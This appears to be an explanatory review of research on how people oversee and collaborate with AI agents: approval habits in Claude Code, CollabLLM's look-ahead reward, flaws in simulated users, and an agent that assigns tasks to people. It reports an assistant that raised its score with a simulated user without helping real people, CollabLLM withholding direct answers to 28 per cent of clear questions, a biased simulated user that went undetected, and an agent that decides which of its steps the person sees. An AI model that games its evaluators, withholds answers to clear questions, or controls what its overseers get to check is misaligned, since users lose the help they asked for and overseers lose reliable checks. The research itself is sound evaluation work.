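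People check an agent's work differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. According to Anthropic figures summarised on jc-aiwiki, new users switched this off in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, which could take less effort without being less careful.

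Users in the *SWE-chat* dataset corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 46 per cent of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5 per cent. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. About 59 per cent of the code they wrote ended up in a commit, up from 44 per cent in an earlier release. Some of the rest was still useful, since a discarded attempt can show a developer what they want. A language model rated most sessions as ultimately successful.

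In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 80 students researched topics in pairs, using either language-model agents or ordinary search tools. Students felt their workload was lower with the agents. When the agent searched the web and summarised what it found, they also inspected less of the evidence. The reports they wrote afterwards used more of their own wording but were less rich than those based on ordinary search.

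### Training a model to look ahead

One reason that models guess instead of asking is that training usually rewards each reply by itself, and a question looks less helpful than an answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded each reply for how the rest of the conversation was likely to go. During training, a language model playing the user continued the conversation from that reply several times. The reply's reward was the average reward of the resulting conversations, where

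reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. Each token that the user has to read or write adds a penalty of λ, up to a total of 1. If λ were 0.0001, a conversation of 2,000 tokens would lose 0.2 points, and tokens beyond the first 10,000 would add no further penalty.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it first with simulated users. The middle column shows the same model prompted to ask questions, without this training.

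| Result with simulated users | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Model's tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The trained model, CollabLLM, did better while using fewer words, although it still failed most of the programming and maths problems. In a later test, 201 real people each wrote a document with one of the three versions. People were 17.6 per cent more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the comparison models and spent 10.4 per cent less time than with the original. The version prompted to ask questions was the slowest, and one person complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

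Training didn't fully solve that problem. In a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But as with the robot that confirmed instructions, a question is worth asking only when it saves more effort than it takes. CollabLLM also failed to give a direct answer to 28 per cent of clear questions, compared with 10 per cent for the original.

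### How far to trust simulated users

CollabLLM learned from a simulated user and helped real people, but this kind of training doesn't always help them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks.

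One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. The assistant trained with it improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 when tested with that simulated user, but real people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The other simulated user was trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots, and people preferred the assistant trained with it 58 per cent of the time. Using a larger model as the simulated user helped when it was trained on real messages, but not when it was only told to play a person.

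Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing model, so the two results are in some tension, but the studies used different models and rewards. CollabLLM's reward depended partly on how well the finished work matched a correct answer or target text, so it may be harder to earn by pleasing an easy-going simulated user.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start, pushed back less when things went wrong and often gave more favorable ratings. An agent tested only with simulated users may therefore seem to need much less repair than it would with people.

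Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The travel-planning experiment used a single simulated user, and no agent gained more than 5.4 points after its first draft. The two studies used different tasks and scores, but gains that small are weak evidence of how the agents would do with real people.

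Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers deliberately biased a simulated user towards one agent. The bias changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the four sets of tests they examined detected it. Newer projects start from records of real work. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) bases simulated programmers on recorded sessions with coding agents, and *Kolab* (2026) collects long workflows of professionals such as architects.

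### Letting the agent assign the work

In most of these systems, the user decides what to ask for and when to step in. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. Its agent splits up the task, does most of it and calls on the person for particular steps, much as agents call on a calculator or a search engine. Before starting, each person fills in a profile of what they are good at, what they know or prefer, and which decisions they want to keep. The agent then asks for help when a step needs judgement or creativity, private information, or someone's permission.

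Thirty-two people tested the agent, half by planning trips and half by outlining stories. Each did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with the agent and one with an ordinary assistant that waited for instructions. Both systems used GPT-4o.

| | Ordinary assistant | Agent that assigns work |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plan accuracy | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Story quality, scored by a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
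| Mental effort reported for stories | 87.9 | 70.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and human judges also preferred the stories written with the agent in charge. Reported effort also fell for travel planning, but not significantly (p = 0.08). Participants said they had to manage the ordinary assistant by rewording requests and checking results.

The agent given control also guided people step by step, encouraged them and drew on their profiles, so the comparison doesn't show that control itself caused the difference in results. An ordinary assistant with the same profiles and friendly manner might have closed part of the gap.

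Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding points where people can pause and take control. Someone carried along in a 15-minute task can still read the whole plan at the end, but after an agent has worked for a day, there may be too much to read. If the agent chooses when to involve the person, that choice affects which of its mistakes the person has a chance to catch.
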